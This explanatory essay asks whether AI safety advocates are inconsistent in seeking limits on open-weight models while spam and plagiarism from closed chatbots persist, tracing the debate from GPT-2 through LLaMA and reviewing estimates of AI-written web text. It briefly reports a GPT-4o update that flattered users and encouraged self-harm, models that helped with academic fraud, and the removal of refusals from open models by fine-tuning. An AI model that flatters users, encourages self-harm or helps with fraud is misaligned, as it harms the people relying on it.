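# Are AI safety advocates inconsistent in targeting open models while spam and plagiarism go unaddressed?

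## What exactly is the criticism?

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for policies against severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems. Some of them have called for limits on AI models that anyone can download and run. Critics say this concern is selective. Commercial chatbots that nobody can download are just as readily used for spam, student cheating and other harms that people encounter every week, and the critics say advocates have done little about those harms. Whether the criticism is fair depends partly on how the two kinds of model work and partly on which advocates have asked for which policies.

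### Open and closed models

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, study it, or train it further ("fine-tune" it) to change its behavior.

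An open model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. Specialists usually say "open-weight", because most of these developers withhold the training data and code that "open source" would normally include. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to full releases of weights, data and code, but the distinction that matters in this dispute is whether the weights are public. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open models. It also cites a UK government estimate from July 2026 that leading open models are only four to seven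 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

Developers safeguard models against harmful use in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights, and they use filters, monitoring and account bans on their own servers. Somebody who downloads an open model can run it without the server-side safeguards and can fine-tune the refusals away. People have already done this to thousands of open text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Users can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer can watch for these attempts and respond.

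The difference between open and closed models is widest after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If it had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it or recall existing copies. Hosting sites can remove a model, but that mostly stops only casual users. The developer of an open model also cannot see how people use it or trace abuse to a source. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer cannot even ensure that the output is labeled as AI-made. The developer therefore has to take most of its precautions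 before publication, by filtering the training data or giving small groups access first.

Suppose a student wants an essay on the causes of the First World War to hand in as her own. If she asks ChatGPT, the request goes to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "academic dishonesty" and spam, and the company monitors use and can withdraw access. In principle, it could refuse her request or close her account. But ChatGPT writes the essay because nothing in the request shows that she intends to cheat; a tutor preparing a sample essay would type the same words. If she asks a copy of Qwen running on her own laptop, it also writes the essay, but the request stays on the laptop, where Qwen's developer, Alibaba, cannot see or stop it. Her teacher will struggle to prove anything in either case. OpenAI tells educators that, in its experience, AI-text detectors are not reliable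 enough for judgments about students.

Control over the weights therefore does very little to prevent spam and plagiarism. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made this point in *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023. They wrote that misuse by people who only want to save time or make money "does not rely on open-source models", and that OpenAI "can't possibly prevent" students from generating essays. If one company's chatbot refused, users might just go elsewhere. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a small interview study in computer science education, three students said they would switch to another chatbot if theirs refused to write essays.

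"Can't possibly" is too strong for flagrant requests, though. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reported a test of 13 models in which all of them would assist with academic fraud or junk science, but some were much more resistant than others, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found that models can identify a breach of research integrity when asked, but do not always refuse to help commit one. They refused more often when given a standing instruction to consider the norms of responsible research. The developer of a closed model can apply such an instruction to every user of its app, so closed companies could do somewhat more than they do now, mostly where the request itself makes the cheating obvious.

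### Two senses of plagiarism

"Plagiarism" has two meanings in arguments about AI, and a different party is at fault in each. In the classroom sense, a person passes off a machine's text as their own. California State University San Marcos tells its students that this now counts as plagiarism, even if they only borrow the structure and key ideas of an AI-written essay. The user is at fault here, for deceiving a teacher, an editor or a reader.

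Authors who complain of plagiarism are accusing AI developers of training models on books and articles without permission, after which the models may reproduce passages from them. This complaint concerns training data and copyright law. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, recalls that Anthropic paid authors a large settlement after building a library of pirated books, although he thinks training is a form of reading that copyright should not restrict. Given this history, AI companies are also accused of hypocrisy for objecting when rivals train on their models' outputs ("distillation"). The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, thinks that companies sued over allegedly pirated books should explain better why they object.

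The criticism of safety advocates is mostly about people passing off AI-generated text as their own. The usual examples are homework and the machine-written submissions that have overwhelmed a science-fiction magazine and a question-and-answer site. The criticism is less about developers copying books to train their models, and publishing a model's weights has little bearing on whether its developer was entitled to do that, because the copying comes first.

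### The argument in four steps

Critics rarely set the charge out in full. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Safety advocates press for limits on open models.
2. The commonest AI harms come largely through closed products.
3. Safety advocates do little about those common harms.
4. So their concern about AI harm is selective.

There is evidence that advocates have pressed for limits on open models. An essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, which the newsletter Ben's Bites (2024) reposted, lists safety groups whose proposals would have barred the open release of models already in use. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, suggested strict obligations for any system trained with 10^23 or more arithmetical operations, a threshold that Meta's open model Llama 2 had already exceeded. 1a3orn concedes that not every safety group wants such restrictions.

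The claim about closed products is plausible for essays and for junk articles that chase search traffic, since neither requires anyone to defeat a safeguard. It is less plausible for spam that consists of fraudulent email. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) reports that researchers from SentinelOne and Censys found hackers exploiting thousands of open models for scams and phishing, helped by the removal of safety features. The allegation that advocates do "little" about spam and plagiarism needs a standard of comparison. They might do little relative to the size of the harm and still do as much about spam as about open models.

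Even if all the factual claims are true, it isn't necessarily a fault to focus on some harms and not others, just as it isn't a fault for a charity to help only earthquake victims. Advocates are inconsistent only if their reason for limiting open models applies equally to spam and plagiarism. It does if their reason is simply that AI helps people do harm. But if their reason is that nobody can recall published weights and a single misuse might kill a great many people, it doesn't apply to spam or plagiarism, and the advocates are consistent even if they are wrong on other grounds.

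### What critics conclude from it

Some critics infer bad faith and think that talk of safety hides a commercial or political aim. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher and educator, writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work now aims at "stoking fears to pursue regulatory capture", which means frightening governments into rules that protect established firms. He adds that makers of closed models are stepping up their lobbying against open competitors. Mishcon de Reya makes a political version of the charge. It argues that Anthropic's worry about China is about capability in the wrong state's hands, which may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument. The charge of bad faith holds only if the people who press for limits gain from them, and if that gain explains their position better than the fear they profess. Neglect of spam is weak evidence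 of bad faith, because someone who sincerely expected a pandemic would neglect spam too.

Other critics accept that the advocates are sincere but dispute their priorities. Their criticism holds only if everyday harms outweigh the catastrophic harms, weighted by probability, that limits on open models would prevent, and if the advocates could achieve something by working on spam instead. Some estimates count against the first condition. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, written by a safety researcher, considers models good enough to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons. It estimates that releasing them openly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of those deaths come from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which the author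 puts at 30 million dead. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths comes to only 30,000, so the larger figure needs a chance nearer 0.3%, or worse pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on how many halfway competent bioterrorists exist. Even a tenth of the estimate would be a lot of deaths to weigh against harms like plagiarism, so critics would do best to challenge the assumed number of bioterrorists.

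The remaining version of the criticism is that AI safety advocates apply a double standard of evidence, accepting thin evidence against open models while not campaigning against well-documented harms from closed products. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives the best-known example. In October 2023, MIT researchers examined what a malicious user could learn from open models about making pandemic pathogens, and urged policymakers to prevent the spread of weights. They did not check how much of that information was already on the internet. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison and found no significant advantage for participants with a language model. The MIT study had left out the marginal risk, which is the danger open models add to what closed models and existing technology already allow. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn checked every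 citation on biological risk in a policy paper against powerful open models and found "an illusion of evidence", much of it resting on one experiment without a control group.

To support this version of the criticism, critics must show that the same people would have rejected such evidence for a harm they cared less about, and that the stakes do not justify the difference. Advocates do appeal to the stakes. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not prove safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Such precaution can be reasonable, but it requires some independent reason to think the danger is real, and a study without a baseline does not provide one. The models in these disputes date from 2023, so the criticism applies more to how advocates argued then than to what open models can do now.

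### Who counts as a safety advocate

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who counts himself among them, describes a loose alliance whose members fear that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. It takes in effective altruists, rationalists and campaigners for a pause in AI development. Most safety organisations, he writes, have stayed quietly neutral on open models. He knows of none that makes them the centrepiece of its activism, though a few have proposed policies that open models could not survive. Opinion within the alliance varies a good deal. Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system in which developers publish weights once they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The writer danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants to stop frontier AI development altogether and says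 that this does not require a ban on open models. (The author discloses a job at a company that serves them.)

AI companies are a separate group, and their positions on open models do not match what their commercial interests would predict. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell access to closed models, but Masnick notes that they did so only after their absence had become news. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Government officials had their own reasons. The Trump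 administration weighed sanctions against Chinese labs over the alleged theft of American AI research, which has little to do with pandemics and nothing to do with spam.

A critic who treats these groups as one can combine an official's call for restrictions, the motive suggested by Anthropic's sales, and the silence about spam of a nonprofit that sells nothing. The charge of inconsistency holds only if all three apply to the same actor. Merging the groups can also give advocates undeserved credit for OpenAI's rule against academic dishonesty. People from different camps do work together, though. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety worked on the paper by Casper and colleagues with Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, who had helped write the Stanford critique of the evidence against open models.

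## Where did the criticism come from?

Spam first entered the argument about open models as a reason to restrict them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses that the company could imagine, none of them catastrophic: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The charge of selective concern developed over the next five years, as closed products began to produce junk text and the case for keeping weights private came to depend on more serious dangers.

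### GPT-2 and its staged release

At first OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters (weights), while the largest had 1.5 billion. It described the decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement. Over the following nine months OpenAI released the larger versions one by one, in what it called a staged release, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out.

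Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported what OpenAI learned in the meantime. They divided possible abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, programmers who could build a product such as a webspam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They watched online forums where the less sophisticated abusers gather. Some users discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the researchers saw nobody write code to do so, and they thought press coverage of the model had prompted much of the talk. This was decent evidence about ordinary spammers but very little evidence about states, which do not plan operations on public forums. When OpenAI published the largest version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

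By August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it had only delayed access to it. Researchers at Cornell also found that readers rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI considered this a reason to publish.

OpenAI staff anticipated in 2019 that misuse might come through an easy public service and that schools might have to deal with it. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages in bulk, but they expected somebody to eventually build a public interface that made it easy. They called this "a substantial threat" because simple tools let unskilled people do harm. They also suggested that platforms track metadata, such as how long a text took to write, and gave the education system as a place where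 this might help detect language models.

Some researchers thought OpenAI should not have held GPT-2 back at all. Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* took the other side, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

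In drawing his distinction, Zhang conceded that a sufficiently dangerous destructive technology should never be easy to obtain, so someone in the later dispute who fears that an open model will help to make a virus can agree with everything he wrote about GPT-2. His remedy, public awareness, also suits fake news better than spam. It may stop readers from believing a false article, but it does not help an editor who has to read many machine-written stories to find the human ones.

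### Spam on a closed model

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for spam. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, named both spam and fraudulent academic essays as possible misuses. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) remarked that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. Safety and revenue were both reasons to keep the weights private, so outsiders could not tell from the decision alone how much each had influenced it.

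*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a workshop at which researchers disagreed about whether people with bad intentions would find language models worth using. One participant suspected that human labor might remain the cheaper way to produce disinformation, while others thought automation would cost far less. The researchers agreed that someone should investigate the economics.

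Some evidence soon came from OpenAI's own customers. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political influence campaigns. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier campaigns had relied on long articles, but it found that this had little effect on violations of its rules. The misuse it had not expected, or had underestimated, included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

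Critics can conclude from this that keeping a model's weights private does not prevent spammers from using it. OpenAI can reply that it found and stopped these spammers only because they had to use its servers. It could not have done this with people running GPT-2 on their own machines.

### The LLaMA leak

In late February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone leaked the weights through the forum 4chan. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* that anyone could now download LLaMA and alter it. She described a split between researchers who wanted outsiders to be able to examine such systems and critics who thought openness would help bad actors. Meta said it would keep sharing models with researchers.

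The first warning was about spam. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who went on to lead the AI safety group Palisade Research, telling his followers to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing". CyberScoop judged that adapting LLaMA for more harmful tasks would take considerable technical skill, but that anyone with the model could already use it to write spam or disinformation.

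Narayanan and Kapoor published *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* within days of the leak, in response to predictions like these. They wrote that open models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been available for years, yet they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They did know of many cases of other misuse. Students were cheating on homework, and machine-written submissions had overrun a question-and-answer site and a science-fiction magazine. The technology news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors, a university had sent a machine-written message of condolence after a shooting, and search results were filling with spam.

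Narayanan and Kapoor explained the contrast by distinguishing malicious misuse, which is "intended to harm the recipient in some way", from non-malicious misuse, in which "someone is just trying to save time or make a buck". They acknowledged that some cases would be hard to classify. Only malicious users have much to gain from a model without safeguards, so this distinction became the basis for the claim that common harms do not depend on open weights. Weidinger and colleagues, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), had already treated malicious uses as a separate class, defined by a person's intention to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor added a name for the careless and self-interested uses and connected them to the debate over open weights. They did not say which model was used in each of their examples, so their list shows that such misuse was common but not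 how much of it came from closed products.

They also had an explanation for the missing scams. The philosopher Seth Lazar had suggested that people who run influence campaigns already have plenty of lies, which are easy to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor thought spam might be similar, because the hard part for a spammer is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. They cited a paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that Nigerian scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible reply.

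This support did not last. Jenna Burrell, who had spent years doing fieldwork, objected that Herley relied on thought experiments. She said that scammers could not easily move money from abroad, though he assumed they could, and that their stories had become more plausible over time, when his theory implied the opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor added her objections to the post and called them a compelling reason not to rely on Herley's arguments about scams from Nigeria. They also wrote that the biggest threat was probably a model's ability to hold a personalized conversation. That fits awkwardly with the argument about cost, because a scammer who has to answer every reply by hand needs to screen out skeptics early, while one with a chatbot can keep talking to all of them.

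For non-malicious misuse, the argument about cost leads to the opposite conclusion. A science-fiction magazine used to receive a manageable number of stories partly because a story takes days to write. Once a chatbot could write one in seconds, anyone hoping for a fee could send in dozens. Chatbots removed the main obstacle to flooding a magazine, whereas a scammer with a chatbot still has to find a victim. If this is right, it would explain why malicious and non-malicious misuse had developed so differently by March 2023.

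Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a test of their own view. They said people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious misuse were still "conspicuously absent" some months after the leak. Evidence that criminals used language models in real attacks, or that open models enabled more of this than ChatGPT already did, would count against publishing weights. A colleague, Matt Salganik, asked whether malicious users might simply be harder to catch. One of the two replied that this was implausible because software that detects machine-written text works fairly well on large samples, even though it is unreliable on single items.

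The reply understated how serious Salganik's worry was. OpenAI knew about the medical spam because it could monitor its own customers, but nobody could monitor people running LLaMA at home. A few months without reported misuse would therefore have been weaker evidence of safety for LLaMA than for GPT-3.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the post that they had no opinion on whether companies should publish weights, because misuse was only one consideration. They wanted to dispel unsupported claims about misuse, and they warned that companies selling closed models had an interest in spreading such claims. They asked the companies to publish audits of how people used and abused their models, and asked social media platforms to report how much machine-written misinformation they carried.

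### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, three months after the leak, two senators sent Mark Zuckerberg another list of dangers that began with spam. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote that people might misuse LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy, among other things. They asked what risks Meta had assessed beforehand, whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an interface instead, and what it had done to track the use of LLaMA in fraud and spam aimed at its own users.

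The senators' evidence offers a rough check on Narayanan and Kapoor's test. The only misuse of LLaMA they cited was people using it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, though they found it "easy to imagine" spammers adopting the model. Their worst examples involving text came from ChatGPT, a closed product, which people had used for malware, phishing campaigns, financial fraud and obscene material involving children. They also cited Stable Diffusion, an open image model, which people had used to make pornographic fakes of real women.

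Critics of the campaign against open models had a strong example in two senators who put spam first among the dangers of LLaMA, an open model. OpenAI had already caught spammers using GPT-3, and the senators themselves cited phishing campaigns written with ChatGPT. But the senators did not contradict themselves, because they conceded that closed models did harm and argued that the developer of a closed model could respond to abuse, while LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money, while LLaMA complied. The difference in safeguards is real but modest, since a fraudster could ask ChatGPT for an affectionate note from a son in difficulties without mentioning the pretense.

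Part of the irony also comes from two uses of the word "spam". Narayanan and Kapoor counted junk web pages made to attract search traffic as non-malicious misuse, and scam emails as malicious. The senators mentioned spam alongside fraud and seem to have meant scam emails. A model without safeguards does add some risk of those, but the senators had less reason to single out open models over junk pages.

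VentureBeat collected reactions from people who worked on or studied open software. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped create a widely used anti-spam system and whose company Together was building open models, said spammers would not use LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. He thought it was often better to regulate how a technology is used than whether it is available. Others suspected a commercial motive. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, compared the episode to Microsoft's hostility to the free operating system Linux in the 1990s, and saw Microsoft acting through OpenAI. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working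 together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified to the same subcommittee three weeks before, but neither Weber nor Falcon offered evidence of coordination.

Prakash defended open models by arguing that language models are useless to spammers. That conflicts with the charge of selective concern, because if he is right, nobody can blame safety advocates for ignoring spam from closed models. His claim was about email, where mass mailing was already almost free, so it could be true even as junk articles and magazine submissions multiplied. But someone who relies on it cannot consistently complain that closed chatbots are filling inboxes.

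### Extinction and present harms

A separate complaint, older than the leak, is that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. It became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It mentioned leaked models only in a request for watermarking, to track them and to help people tell real content from synthetic, and it did not ask anyone to stop publishing weights.

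Narayanan and Kapoor's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) matched three of the institute's fears with problems that already existed. Where the institute feared floods of propaganda, they pointed to careless reliance on chatbots. CNET, for example, had found errors in 41 of 77 machine-drafted articles. Where it feared the automation of all jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment and to workers who filtered toxic content for less than two dollars an hour. Where it feared the loss of control over civilization, they pointed to chatbots that leaked confidential data. They wrote that worries from science fiction had "diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks".

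They also wrote that fear of malicious disinformation gave companies a perfect justification for keeping their models locked down, and that the exaggeration in the institute's letter would probably lead to more secrecy. They considered containment hopeless anyway, since a version of LLaMA already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred to regulate each application under product safety and consumer protection law. Their argument connects the complaint about distraction to the dispute over open weights. In their view, attention to a speculative harm leads companies to close their models, while the harms people actually suffer continue through the closed products.

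Other critics kept to the broader complaint. The institute's letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, as its first reference, and four of that paper's authors objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", an explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power. By theft they meant plagiarism by developers, not students. "None" was too strong, since they endorsed the letter's request for watermarking, which addresses synthetic media. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

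The institute answered the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It called present harms deeply concerning and said that work on them and work on future dangers were not mutually exclusive. It also listed measures it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. Supporting a law is some evidence of concern, but it does not show how an organization divides its time and money, which is what critics who speak of distraction dispute.

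The argument resumed at the end of May, when Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance, whereas people could start reducing existing harms at once. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work on present AI. Their point about urgency, unlike their point about trust, depends on a forecast from 2023, and AI has advanced very quickly since.

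Similar pieces followed in the general press. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. An editorial carried by the AI Now Institute argued that visions of all-powerful machines encourage investment and an arms race between countries, and let executives decide who counts as an expert. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* based its charge of hypocrisy on competition rather than neglected harms. It argued that a pause aimed at OpenAI would let competitors catch up, including companies whose staff had signed the call.

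### Who makes which charge

Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to making the full criticism, arguing in one post that common misuse does not need open models and in the next that speculative fears draw attention away from real harms and encourage secrecy. But they took no side on whether companies should publish weights, and they suspected the companies selling closed models, rather than safety advocates, of self-interest. Zhang, Manning and Prakash defended the release of particular models without accusing anyone of neglecting other harms.

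Gebru and colleagues, in their statement, and Lazar and colleagues, in their article, made only the broader complaint and did not discuss limits on open models. People who defend open release may even find the position of Gebru and colleagues unwelcome, because it would hold the builders of AI systems responsible for what their products put out. A company that can monitor its model on its own servers could meet that rule more easily than one that has released its weights.

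Those who named spam as a reason for limits were mostly a company deciding how to release its own models and two senators questioning another company, rather than safety advocates. Ladish is the clearest exception, but only in a single remark on social media.

By March 2024 OpenAI's reasons had changed too. Responding to a US government request for comments on models with public weights, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had worried about phishing emails in 2019. It now proposed that developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks, and its own tests covered cyberattacks, persuasion tailored to individuals, AI acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also said that keeping weights private had helped it stop hackers working for states, who could otherwise have run the models on their own hardware. Critics such as 1a3orn and the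 Stanford researchers had likewise turned to the evidence about biological weapons. While spam was a stated reason for restricting open models, critics could accuse people of caring about it only when an open model might produce it. Once spam was no longer a stated reason, critics had to accuse people worried about AI of doing little about spam at all.

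## How much spam and plagiarism does AI produce, and with which models?

By 2025 AI was writing about half of the spam in one large collection of email, and by 2026 it had written or edited between a tenth and a third of English web pages. Critics are right that machine-written text is widespread. Their other factual premise, that it comes mainly through closed products, is harder to test, because it is seldom possible to tell from a text which model wrote it. The amount of AI text also doesn't measure harm, since the web page figure includes pages that aren't spam, such as a florist's home page tidied up with ChatGPT.

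### How detectors estimate an AI share

Most of the figures come from detectors, which are programs that judge whether a machine wrote a text. Some are language models trained on labeled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine writing tends to be more predictable. All of them flag some human text (false positives) and miss some AI text. A detector's sensitivity is the proportion of AI text it catches.

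Anyone who wants the AI share of a large collection has to correct for both mistakes. If *p* is the true share, *s* the sensitivity and *e* the false-positive rate, the detector will flag a share

*f* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *e*

and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

AI-text detectors can flag human writing more often than intended. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on 5.1 million web pages archived between 2019 and 2026. It caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text on a standard benchmark. They had set it to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text.

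Suppose that AI wrote 5% of a collection of 10,000 pages. At those error rates, the detector catches 360 of the 500 AI pages and wrongly flags about 428 of the 9,500 human ones. It therefore flags 788 pages, or 7.9% of the collection, and most of them are human. The formula recovers the true share, since (7.9 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5) is 5%. A researcher who trusted the benchmark's 1% false positive rate would instead get (7.9 − 1) / (72 − 1), or 9.7%, nearly double the true share. When the AI share is high, the raw count is too low. If AI wrote a third of the pages, the detector would flag only 27%, because it would miss more AI pages than it wrongly flagged human ones.

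The careful studies therefore measure false positives on the same kind of text they study, using examples from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Visokay and colleagues found that the rate varied widely even among web pages and reached 28.5% on bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. On English pages, the researchers added a second detector, Binoculars, which relies on how predictable the text is. Both detectors wrongly flagged only 5,278 of 1.77 million older pages, or about 0.3%. A page that both flag is therefore much more likely to contain AI text than a page that only one flags.

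### Web pages

Estimates of the AI share of the web range from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers count different things. Visokay and colleagues looked at all the pages in a web archive, old and new. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of 490,000 pages, also covered old and new pages, but looked at recent ones separately as well. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, counted only new material.

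| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
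| Graphite | New articles written mainly by AI | Early 2026 | 50% |

Pew's estimate of 10% is hard to reconcile with the 33% from Visokay and colleagues, because both describe English pages of any age in the summer of 2026, and both studies used Open Pangram on the same archive, Common Crawl. The estimates differ partly because Pew used a stricter setting, which flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. That setting also misses more AI text, and Pew did not correct for this. Visokay and colleagues corrected for missed AI text and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. But if Pew's setting still caught 72% of AI pages, the correction would raise its estimate only to about 13%. For the two studies to agree, Pew's setting would have to miss about seven AI pages in ten. It might, since pages that a chatbot has only lightly edited are easy to miss, but neither study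 establishes that it does.

Pew Research Center checked its results by running 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same developer. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but detectors that flag few pages will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether AI text is still spreading, but their findings can both be true. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% for five quarters, and guessed that publishers had noticed such articles doing badly in search results. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages was rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. The overall share will keep rising as long as AI writes a larger share of new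 pages than of old ones.

Most of the growth in AI text is on sites that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the bottom group. The two lowest groups, which consist of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, accounted for 79% of the increase since the end of 2021. The figure for government sites was 5.8% of pages.

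These studies count AI-edited pages as well as wholly generated ones, so their totals include many ordinary businesses that used a chatbot to write copy. Critics who complain of junk mean something narrower, such as "unreliable AI-generated news" websites. The ratings company NewsGuard had counted 1,254 of these by 2025, according to *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine text. That is few compared with the millions of sites on the web, but one site can publish a great many articles.

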